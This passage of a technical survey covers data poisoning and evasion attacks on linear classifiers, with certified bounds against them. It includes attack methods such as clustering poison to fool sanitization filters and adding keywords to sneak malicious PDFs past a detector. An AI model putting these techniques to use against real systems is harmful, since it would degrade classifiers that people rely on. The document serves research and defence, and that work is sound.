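The reasoning comes from an exactly solvable case with two Gaussian classes on a line, the hinge loss, and a weight that can only be +1 or −1. The best attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the allowed interval, labelled +1 at the left end and −1 at the right. Suppose the class means are at −2 and 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the poisoning budget is 3%. If the poison can go only as far as 10, it shifts the boundary by about 0.12 and raises the error from 2.28% to 2.36%. If it can go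 as far as about 96, it can change the weight from +1 to −1, which raises the error to 98%. With means at −1 and 1, a distance of 53 is enough to change the weight.

If the weight can take any value, the balance used for the ten examples on a line gives a simpler rule: the poison cancels the clean data's effect when separability divided by size falls below ε. In the example with means at −2 and 2, this happens at a distance of 67.

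| Dataset (SVM) | Separability / spread | Separability / size | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.65 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 6.92 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Dogfish | 5.14 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 6.6 |
| Enron | 1.18 | 0.01 | 31.9 |
| Filtered Enron | 1.18 | 0.01 | 33.1 |

The classifier's error rises sharply only on the two Enron datasets, which are also the only ones with values below 0.03 in the size column. Its error on filtered Enron was low before the attack, so a low starting error does not prevent a sharp rise.

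This is a correlation over seven datasets, two of which (the Enron pair) contain nearly the same emails. Over all seven, the rise in error has a correlation of −0.89 with the spread ratio and −0.81 with the size ratio. Without the Enron pair, these correlations are −0.65 and −0.88. Adult's high values depend on leaving out test points that the clean classifier already gets wrong. With those points included, its spread ratio is 1.45, not far from Enron's, although poisoning barely affects Adult.

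A further experiment by Suya and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. On MNIST 1–7, they let the poison images have pixel values above 1, which no real image could have. The clean data and clean classifier stayed the same, so only the size of the set of allowed poison images changed.

| Highest pixel value allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability / size | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
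| Rise in error | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

At a ratio of 0.05, the error rises by almost the same amount as for Dogfish, which has the same ratio. But it climbs steadily instead of jumping at 0.03, so the simple rule does not mark a sharp threshold when there are many features and w can turn in other directions. Suya and colleagues also tried to vary separability by replacing easy digits with copies of borderline ones. The rise in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points, but both ratios fell together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

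A dataset that resists poisoning overall may still contain vulnerable groups. Rose and colleagues cite earlier work on ten groups within the Adult dataset, in which random label flipping cost some groups up to 44 percentage points more accuracy than others. In their own tests, a group was easy to attack if a classifier that misclassified it had nearly the same loss on the clean data as the classifier trained on that data. Training will produce the misclassifying classifier only if its advantage in loss on the poison exceeds its disadvantage on the clean data, so a small disadvantage takes little poison to overcome.

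### Pretrained features

When a linear classifier uses features from a larger network, better features should separate the classes more widely. Suya and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and ships. They took features from LeNet, a small early network, and from ResNet18, a deeper one, after different amounts of training. Each feature of a poisoned point had to stay within that feature's range in the clean data.

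Poisoning did less harm when the features were better. The correlation between the rise in error and each ratio was −0.98. However, the training data for the networks in that test had included trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues removed both classes from that data, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for the spread ratio and −0.90 for the size ratio. The comparison involves only a handful of networks, and longer training tends to improve both ratios. It still suggests that better features protect against poisoning more than switching from the hinge loss to the log loss does, provided that nobody has poisoned the network as well.

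### Testing bounded losses

In 2014, Biggio and colleagues suggested repeating their poisoning experiments with bounded losses such as the ramp loss, which limit the effect of any single training point, but they did not run those experiments.

Testing the gradient attack against the ramp loss requires changing the attack as well as the loss in the victim's code. The attack's formula for the direction in which to move the poison point includes that point's coefficient in w as a factor. Under the hinge loss, a badly misclassified point has the largest coefficient allowed. Under the ramp loss, a point with a margin below −1 has a coefficient of zero, so the formula gives no direction and the point doesn't move. The attack starts from a copied example with a flipped label, which will often have a margin below −1. The experimenter would then record no harm, even if a point nearer the boundary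 could have done some.

An attacker who adapts to the ramp loss would concentrate on the region near the boundary and on groups that another classifier could misclassify with little increase in total loss. Under this loss, each poison point can give the target classifier an advantage of at most 2 over the clean classifier. If the target's average ramp loss on clean data is 0.2 higher than the clean classifier's, the attacker needs at least 10% poison, however far out the points lie. This assumes that training finds the global minimum. If training starts from a poisoned hinge solution, it may stay there, as with the ten examples on a line, so a fair test also has to specify the starting point and let the attacker exploit it.

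Xie and colleagues tested their direct 0-1 loss training against perturbed inputs, not poisoned training data. The attacker does not know the classifier's weights, so it trains a substitute, a neural network with two hidden layers, to copy the classifier's predictions. It then uses the substitute's gradients to perturb images and adds those images to the substitute's training data for the next round.

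On CIFAR-10, the 0-1 classifier and a linear SVM both started at about 40% accuracy. After ten rounds, the SVM's accuracy on the perturbed images was 0%, while that of a vote over ten runs of 0-1 training was still roughly 10%. On STL-10, a similar set of larger images, a single 0-1 run also fell close to zero by round 15, while the vote stayed at about 10%.

The classifiers differed in more than their loss. The 0-1 method trained a separate linear classifier for every pair of the ten classes, 45 in all, and the voting version repeated this ten times. The SVM used one classifier per class, with C fixed at 1. A vote over SVMs trained on resampled data also fell to 0%, so voting alone does not explain the gap. Xie and colleagues suspect that the substitute network copies a 0-1 classifier poorly. If so, the result reflects how well the weights stay hidden. An attacker who knows the weights w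 can compute the worst perturbation of a linear classifier from the dual-norm formula, whatever loss produced w.

The results also show that a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. When the attacker added only 50 perturbed images per round on STL-10, the same SVM that had fallen to 0% stayed above 5%, and the 0-1 vote stayed above 20%.

The MNIST simulations by Bao and colleagues, described earlier, show the effect of the loss itself more clearly because they compare bounded and convex losses without a substitute network.

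### Evading a malware detector

In their 2014 study, Biggio and colleagues tested a more realistic attack on inputs. They trained SVMs to recognise malicious PDF files from counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because adding them is easy but removing them can break the file. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

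The attacker almost always got a malicious file past the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attack keeps adding the keyword that counts most towards "harmless", usually /Linearized, until that keyword's count reaches the cap of 100, and then moves on to the next. This is the dual-norm result for a limit on total change, under which only the largest usable weight matters.

The regularisation parameter C made no visible difference. The number of keywords the attacker needs is roughly the file's score divided by the largest usable weight, and scaling w changes both in proportion, so the number stays about the same. C can help only if it changes the direction of w, for example by spreading the weight over more keywords, or the position of the boundary. An attacker who did not know the weights but trained a substitute SVM on only 100 files labelled by the detector did almost as well as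 one who knew them.

An SVM with a Gaussian kernel was harder to evade than the linear one. In this experiment, the shape of the boundary affected how easily the classifier could be evaded, but C did not. Biggio and colleagues used the hinge loss for both SVMs, so they did not test the effect of the loss.

Records from working systems are even harder to interpret. Biggio and colleagues recount how spammers began hiding their text inside images in 2006. Filter designers first tried to read the text by machine, the spammers added visual noise, and the designers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, but the cause is debatable, because the images also took spammers more time and bandwidth to produce and send. The features, the training data and the resources spammers needed all changed over the same few years, so any effect of the classifier's loss function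 is hard to separate from the effects of those changes.

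## Bounds and certificates computed for given datasets

Unlike an attack experiment, a certificate bounds the harm from every possible attack within a stated budget. Some certificates bound the error rate after poisoning, while others give the number of label flips that a single prediction can withstand. Talwar's theorem requires a margin and dense data, but most of these certificates are computed from the dataset itself instead of relying on such conditions.

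### The budget times the worst loss

Suya and colleagues prove a bound that needs very little computation. Suppose the attacker adds up to ε times the number of clean examples, and let v be any fixed linear classifier, such as the one that training on clean data would give. Then, after poisoning,

error on clean data ≤ average clean loss of v + ε · (largest loss of v on any allowed poison point).

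The proof takes four steps:

1. The trained classifier's error is at most its average clean loss, because the loss is never below the 0-1 loss.
2. Adding its loss on the poison cannot lower the total, because losses are never negative.
3. The trained classifier minimises this total, so v's total is at least as large.
4. No poison point costs v more than its worst allowed point.

If the objective includes a norm penalty, the right-hand side also includes the penalty on v. The first step fails for the log loss with natural logarithms, which is 0.69 at margin zero, where the 0-1 loss is 1. Base-2 logarithms fix this.

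If the budget is 3% and the worst poison point has a score margin of −20 under v, the poison adds the following to the bound:

| | Loss at margin −20 | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 21 | 0.63 |
| Log loss, base 2 | 28.9 | 0.87 |
| Ramp loss | 2 | 0.06 |

Even if v has zero clean loss, the hinge bound allows an error of 63%, while the ramp bound allows 6%. The ramp bound would still be 6% at a margin of −2,000.

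The hinge bound can be far too pessimistic. Take the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means at −2 and 2, where the weight can only be +1 or −1 and the poison can be placed as far out as 10. The clean hinge loss is 0.083 and the poison adds 0.33, so the bound is 41%, but the best possible attack causes an error of only 2.36%. Most of the slack comes from the second step. The trained classifier misclassifies the poison, and the bound counts the resulting large loss as possible error on clean data. The bound exceeds 100% once the poison can be placed beyond about 30, although the attacker cannot reverse the weight until the poison can reach about 96.

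### When the bound holds for the ramp loss

Suya and colleagues state their theorem for convex losses, but the four steps don't use convexity, although they do require that training finds the global minimum.

The ten examples on a line show that the bound can fail at a local minimum. If the nine clean examples are the clean data and the flipped one, at distance 12, is the poison, then ε is 1/9. The classifier with w = 1 has zero ramp loss on the clean data and a loss of 2 on the poison, which gives a bound of 22%. The global minimum satisfies this bound, but the local minimum where gradient descent from zero stops violates it, because it misclassifies all nine clean examples.

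The third step only requires the trained classifier's total loss to be no higher than v's, so training need not reach a global minimum. A defender with a small, hand-checked sample could train v on it, then use v as the starting point for ramp-loss training on the full data. Descent never raises the total loss, so wherever it ends, the error is at most v's average clean ramp loss plus 2ε. This guarantee is useful only if v is already a decent classifier.

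### A bound and an attack from the same calculation

The bound holds for every v, so we can search for the v that minimizes it. Halving the weights of v halves its worst margin, from −20 to −10 in the example above, and reduces the hinge term from 0.63 to 0.33. This usually raises the clean loss, because more clean examples then have margins below 1.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) also uses this search to build an attack. The defender discards outliers and then trains on what remains, so the allowed poison points are those that pass the filter. The algorithm starts with a classifier whose weights are all zero. In each round, it finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current classifier, adds that point to the attack, and updates the classifier to reduce its clean loss plus ε times its loss on the new point. Each of these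 classifiers can serve as v, and the algorithm keeps the lowest bound. The collected points form a real attack, which can be tested by retraining on them.

For a convex loss, the upper bound and the total training loss under this attack approach each other as the number of poison points grows. This follows from a minimax argument: when the attacker can spread the poison over many points, it makes almost no difference whether the attacker or the learner moves first. The argument fails for a non-convex loss, and Steinhardt and colleagues warn that their upper bounds would no longer be valid, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

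The tests used a linear SVM on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, with two filters that knew the true class centres. One filter discarded points too far from the centre of their labelled class, and the other discarded points too far from that centre along the line between the two centres. With 30% poison, the certified upper limits on the error were 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack tried pushed the error above 4% on either. Attacks that inserted copies of clean points with the wrong label did much less harm than the algorithm's attack. Testing only those weaker attacks would not have shown how much worse a better attack could be, whereas the certificate limits any further increase in error to a few percentage points.

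Text was harder to certify. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with 89,527 distinct words, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The gap between the attack and the upper bound was also wide, partly because the bound allowed fractional word counts, which real reviews can't have. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the damage to the many irrelevant words, which the attacker can exploit but which don't help separate the classes.

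These certificates are approximate because they assume that the test loss is close to the clean training loss and that the filter's removal of clean examples barely affects training. The second assumption needs checking when the filter is strict, as in one illustration where Steinhardt and colleagues set the cut-offs at the 70th percentile of the clean data. The calculation also needs the clean data, so it can help someone choose a defence in advance but cannot certify a classifier whose training set may already contain poison.

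### Poisoning the filter

A real defender does not know the true class centres and has to estimate them from data that include the poison. An attacker can exploit this by placing many points together, which pulls the estimated centre of a class towards them. This rotates the line between the two centres, so the filter accepts points it would otherwise have rejected.

With 30% poison, this attack raised the error on MNIST 1–7 from 1% to 40%, and on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. The 7% limit was correct for the filter with the true centres, but does not apply to the filter a defender could actually build. With at most 5% poison, MNIST 1–7 remained safe, with a worst-case training loss of 0.12. That figure is less rigorous than the earlier limits because the calculation tries random ways of dividing the poison among a few locations and could miss the worst one.

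*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to evade a wider range of filters. A filter that discards isolated points misses a tight cluster of poison, since each point has close neighbours. Against filters that a few points cannot easily shift, the attacks search for the most harmful points that satisfy the filter's rules. With 3% poison, these attacks raised a linear SVM's error on Enron from 3% to 24%.

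Discarding the examples with the highest loss does not reliably help either. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose poisoned points that have a low loss under the resulting classifier. The ramp loss has a related weakness because it ignores badly misclassified examples, which may be the clean ones if training has produced the attacker's classifier.

Stronger regularisation limits the influence of each poison point, but it can also make poisoning more harmful. Koh and colleagues observe that it can leave the classifier less able to fit the poison and the clean data together, so the classifier loses more accuracy on the clean data when it fits the poison.

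In the simple bound, a filter reduces the largest loss that a poison point can have. If it keeps every margin above −3, a 3% budget adds 0.12 to the hinge bound, compared with 0.63 at −20. Suya and colleagues tried the two centre-based filters on Enron and found that separability divided by size rose from 0.01 to 0.11. The attacks still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8% with the filters, and from 2.9% to 34.8% without them. So the filters shrank the attacker's range about elevenfold, relative to the distance between the classes, but prevented only about a fifth of the increase in error. They did not change the heavy overlap between Enron's classes.

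### Least squares and label flips

Bounds on the error rate do not identify which predictions are safe. Certifying a single prediction against label flips requires showing that no set of m flips changes it, and how hard this is depends on the loss.

It is easiest for the square loss. With no offset, the trained weights are

w = A⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the matrix A depends on the inputs and the penalty but not on the labels. The score of a test input is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ aᵢyᵢ, and flipping label i subtracts exactly 2aᵢyᵢ. The flips do not interact, so the worst set of m flips consists of the m largest contributions.

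Suppose a test input has a score of 0.8, and the four largest contributions to it are 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. Flipping the first three labels subtracts twice their sum, 0.74, and leaves the score positive. Flipping the fourth brings the total to 0.90 and changes the prediction. The prediction is therefore safe against any three flips. Sorting the contributions is enough to prove this, without checking each of the roughly 166 million possible sets of three in a training set of 1,000 examples.

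*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* uses least squares because of this linearity. The method predicts by a majority vote over classifiers trained on randomly flipped labels. A few more flips can change the odds of each vote only slightly, so they cannot overturn a large enough majority. For most losses, measuring the majority would require training many classifiers. With least squares, the score under random flips is a sum of independent terms, so a formula can bound the chance that the score changes sign.

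The drawback is the square loss. On Long and Servedio's four examples with g = 0.04, the classifier that minimizes it misclassifies the penalizers even with clean labels, and proving that a wrong prediction is stable is useless. Results are therefore usually summarized by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose predictions no attack within the budget can change.

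For the log loss and the hinge loss, the limits on how far flips can move w give a certificate that takes little compute. With 10,000 training examples, inputs of length at most 1, a penalty with λ = 0.1 and a test score of 0.5, no set of 499 flips can change the prediction under the log loss, and no set of 249 can under the hinge loss. The prediction may withstand many more flips, since the limits are computed as if every flip moved w in the same direction and as far as possible.

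### Exact certificates for the hinge loss

For the hinge loss, an exact certificate is possible but takes much more computation. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives one for SVMs with any kernel, which includes the linear SVM without an offset.

The attacker's problem has two levels because the SVM's weights depend on which labels the attacker flips. A direct search would have to retrain the SVM for every set of flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training step with the conditions that characterise its solution. An example beyond the margin has coefficient 0, one that violates the margin has coefficient C, and one exactly on the margin can have any coefficient in between. Binary variables can record which case applies to each example and whether its label is flipped, which makes the remaining conditions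 linear without approximation.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. The solver finds the lowest score that any allowed set of flips can give a positively classified test input. If that score is above zero, no allowed set of flips can change the prediction. Otherwise, the solver returns the flips that change it.

This reformulation relies on the shape of the hinge loss. Under the log loss, an example's coefficient is C/(1 + exp(z)), which changes smoothly with the margin z, so a linear program could only approximate it. The ramp loss is piecewise linear, but its optimality conditions also hold at bad local minima. A certificate built on these conditions would have to cover those minima too, so it might fail to certify predictions that would stay the same at the global minimum.

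Certificates also stop being exact when the attacker changes inputs instead of labels. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) applies the same idea to poisoned features. The similarities between examples are then unknown too, so the program has to relax their products with the coefficients. The resulting certificates are valid but may show less robustness than the classifier has.

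Sabanayagam and colleagues apply their method to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The method extends to these networks because a very wide network trained with the hinge loss behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. On the Karate Club graph, a small social network, they found that flipping one label can cut the accuracy of a standard graph network by 50%. They also certify whole test sets jointly, because an attacker has to choose one set of flips for all test inputs, and certifying each input separately can make the classifier look weaker than it is. With the joint certificate, most networks showed a plateau at intermediate numbers of flips, where additional flips did little harm.

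The program's size limits its use, because it needs a variable for every pair of labelled examples, or about 169 million variables for the 13,007 training images in MNIST 1–7. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at a few hundred training points.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that under certain conditions the exact calculation takes polynomial time, and they extend it to regression losses. One easy case is an SVM penalised so strongly that no margin exceeds 1. Every coefficient then equals C, the score is again a weighted sum of the labels, and sorting the contributions gives the exact answer.

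### Voting over separate parts of the data

Another way to handle a large training set is to split it into separate parts, train one classifier on each and let them vote. A flipped label can then affect only one vote. Suppose ten classifiers vote nine to one for class A, with ties going to A. An attacker must change five votes to change the result. If nothing is known about the classifiers, one must assume that a single flip is enough to change a vote, so the certificate covers only four flips.

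That assumption is usually far too pessimistic. If an attacker must change five votes and each takes 20 flips, the attack needs 100 flips, so the overall result is safe against 99. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute the exact number of flips needed to change each part's vote, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the overall result.

On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this calculation certified the median test image against up to 26.5% more label flips than splitting it into 1,000 parts under the pessimistic assumption. The classifiers were very wide networks trained with a regression loss. Much of the apparent need for many small parts therefore came from the pessimistic assumption, which made the certificate loose. The guarantee applies to the vote among these classifiers, not to a single linear classifier trained on all the data.

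### Counting flips without specifying a loss

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who wants one test input to receive a chosen label but does not know which loss the victim uses. They count the fewest training labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits the changed training set perfectly and gives the test input the chosen label. This number equals the fewest errors on the original training labels made by any linear classifier that gives the test input that label.

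They prove that deciding whether this count is below a given number is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method for all datasets is unlikely. The proof turns a graph into a training set, with a negative example for each vertex and a positive one for each edge. For the test input to be labeled negative, every edge must then have at least one endpoint whose label is flipped. Finding the smallest such set of vertices is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

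Gupta and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper bounds on the count. For the lower bound, they split the training set, solve each part exactly with a mixed-integer program and add up the answers. No classifier can make fewer errors on a part than the best one for that part, so the sum cannot exceed the true count. For the upper bound, they add more copies of the test input, with the chosen label, than there are training examples, then train a classifier and count its errors on the original examples.

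Both calculations were run on 15 datasets, and the table shows averages over test inputs for six of them. The last column shows how often a classifier retrained with the label flips from the upper bound gave the test input the chosen label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
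| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38 | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Emo, neural text features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

For one image of a 0 in the digits data, changing two labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit all the training examples and classify the image as a 4. Across all 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to about 31% of the training examples.

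The lower bounds are mostly too weak to use, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets. Splitting is a likely cause, because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on a part with no more examples than features, and such a part adds nothing to the sum. The averages also hide some variation. In the census data, the lower bound is zero for most test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them. The value of 560 for Emo is hard to explain. Gupta and colleagues mention using between 20 and 1,000 parts. Even with 20, each part would have about 584 examples, fewer than the 768 features, so the bound should be close to zero unless many inputs are repeated.

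### Victims who minimise the hinge or log loss

Gupta and colleagues' count requires a linear classifier to fit all the labels after the flips. But training an SVM or logistic regression returns a classifier even if the flips leave the data non-separable, and that classifier may give the test input the attacker's label after far fewer flips.

For example, a dataset on a line could have nine positive examples at 1 and one at 12, and nine negative examples at −1 and one at −12. The attacker wants a test input at 2 to be classified as negative. Any linear classifier that does this gets at least nine of the original labels wrong, so the count is 9. But flipping only the labels at 12 and −12 is enough if the classifier is trained with either convex loss. By the same calculation as for the ten examples, the offset is zero and the weight becomes −0.083 under the hinge loss and −0.040 under the log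 loss, so the input at 2 gets a negative score. A lower bound of 9 would be correct by Gupta and colleagues' definition, but it would not guarantee that classifiers trained with these losses withstand two flips.

Even a victim who minimises the 0-1 loss exactly does not get the full protection, because each flip can remove one error from the attacker's preferred classifier and add one to the victim's. If the count is r and the best classifier makes e errors on the original labels, the attacker needs at least (r − e)/2 flips. In the example this bound is 4.5, so the prediction is safe against four flips.

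Gupta and colleagues compare their upper bound with an earlier method that uses the victim's loss. On SST, a set of film-review sentences represented by word counts, the earlier method needed an average of 67 flips, while their upper bound averaged 1,758. Retraining with the earlier method's flips gave the chosen label 61% of the time. Much of the 1,758 probably comes from examples that no linear classifier could fit even before the attack.

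The upper bound does not guarantee a successful attack on a particular victim either. After the flips, many classifiers may fit the training labels, and training may produce one that leaves the test input's label unchanged. On the five datasets with the lowest upper bounds (at most about 4% of the training examples), retraining gave the test input the chosen label only 17% to 55% of the time.

### Test inputs that cannot be protected

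Some inputs have no useful certificate under any of these losses. Suppose 10,000 training examples share the same input and a fair coin toss decides each label. A classifier trained with the hinge, log, ramp or square loss predicts the majority label, which typically leads by around 100 examples. An attacker who knows the next test example's label and can flip 100 training labels can therefore almost always reverse the majority when it matches that label. Flipping 1% of the labels raises the error from 50% to about 98%.

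*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proof that this problem affects every deterministic learning method. When no classifier fits the data perfectly, an attacker who sees the test example can force an error close to 100%, even if the share η of training examples the attacker can change shrinks as 1/√n. The paper shows that a learner can do better by picking its classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the classifier's training loss grows. Its excess error over the best classifier is then at most of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features plus one.

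If a linear classifier fits the underlying distribution perfectly, a deterministic method can achieve an error of order dη. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is about 0.2% with 20 features and a budget of 0.01%, compared with about 4.6% for the randomised method on data that no linear classifier fits perfectly.
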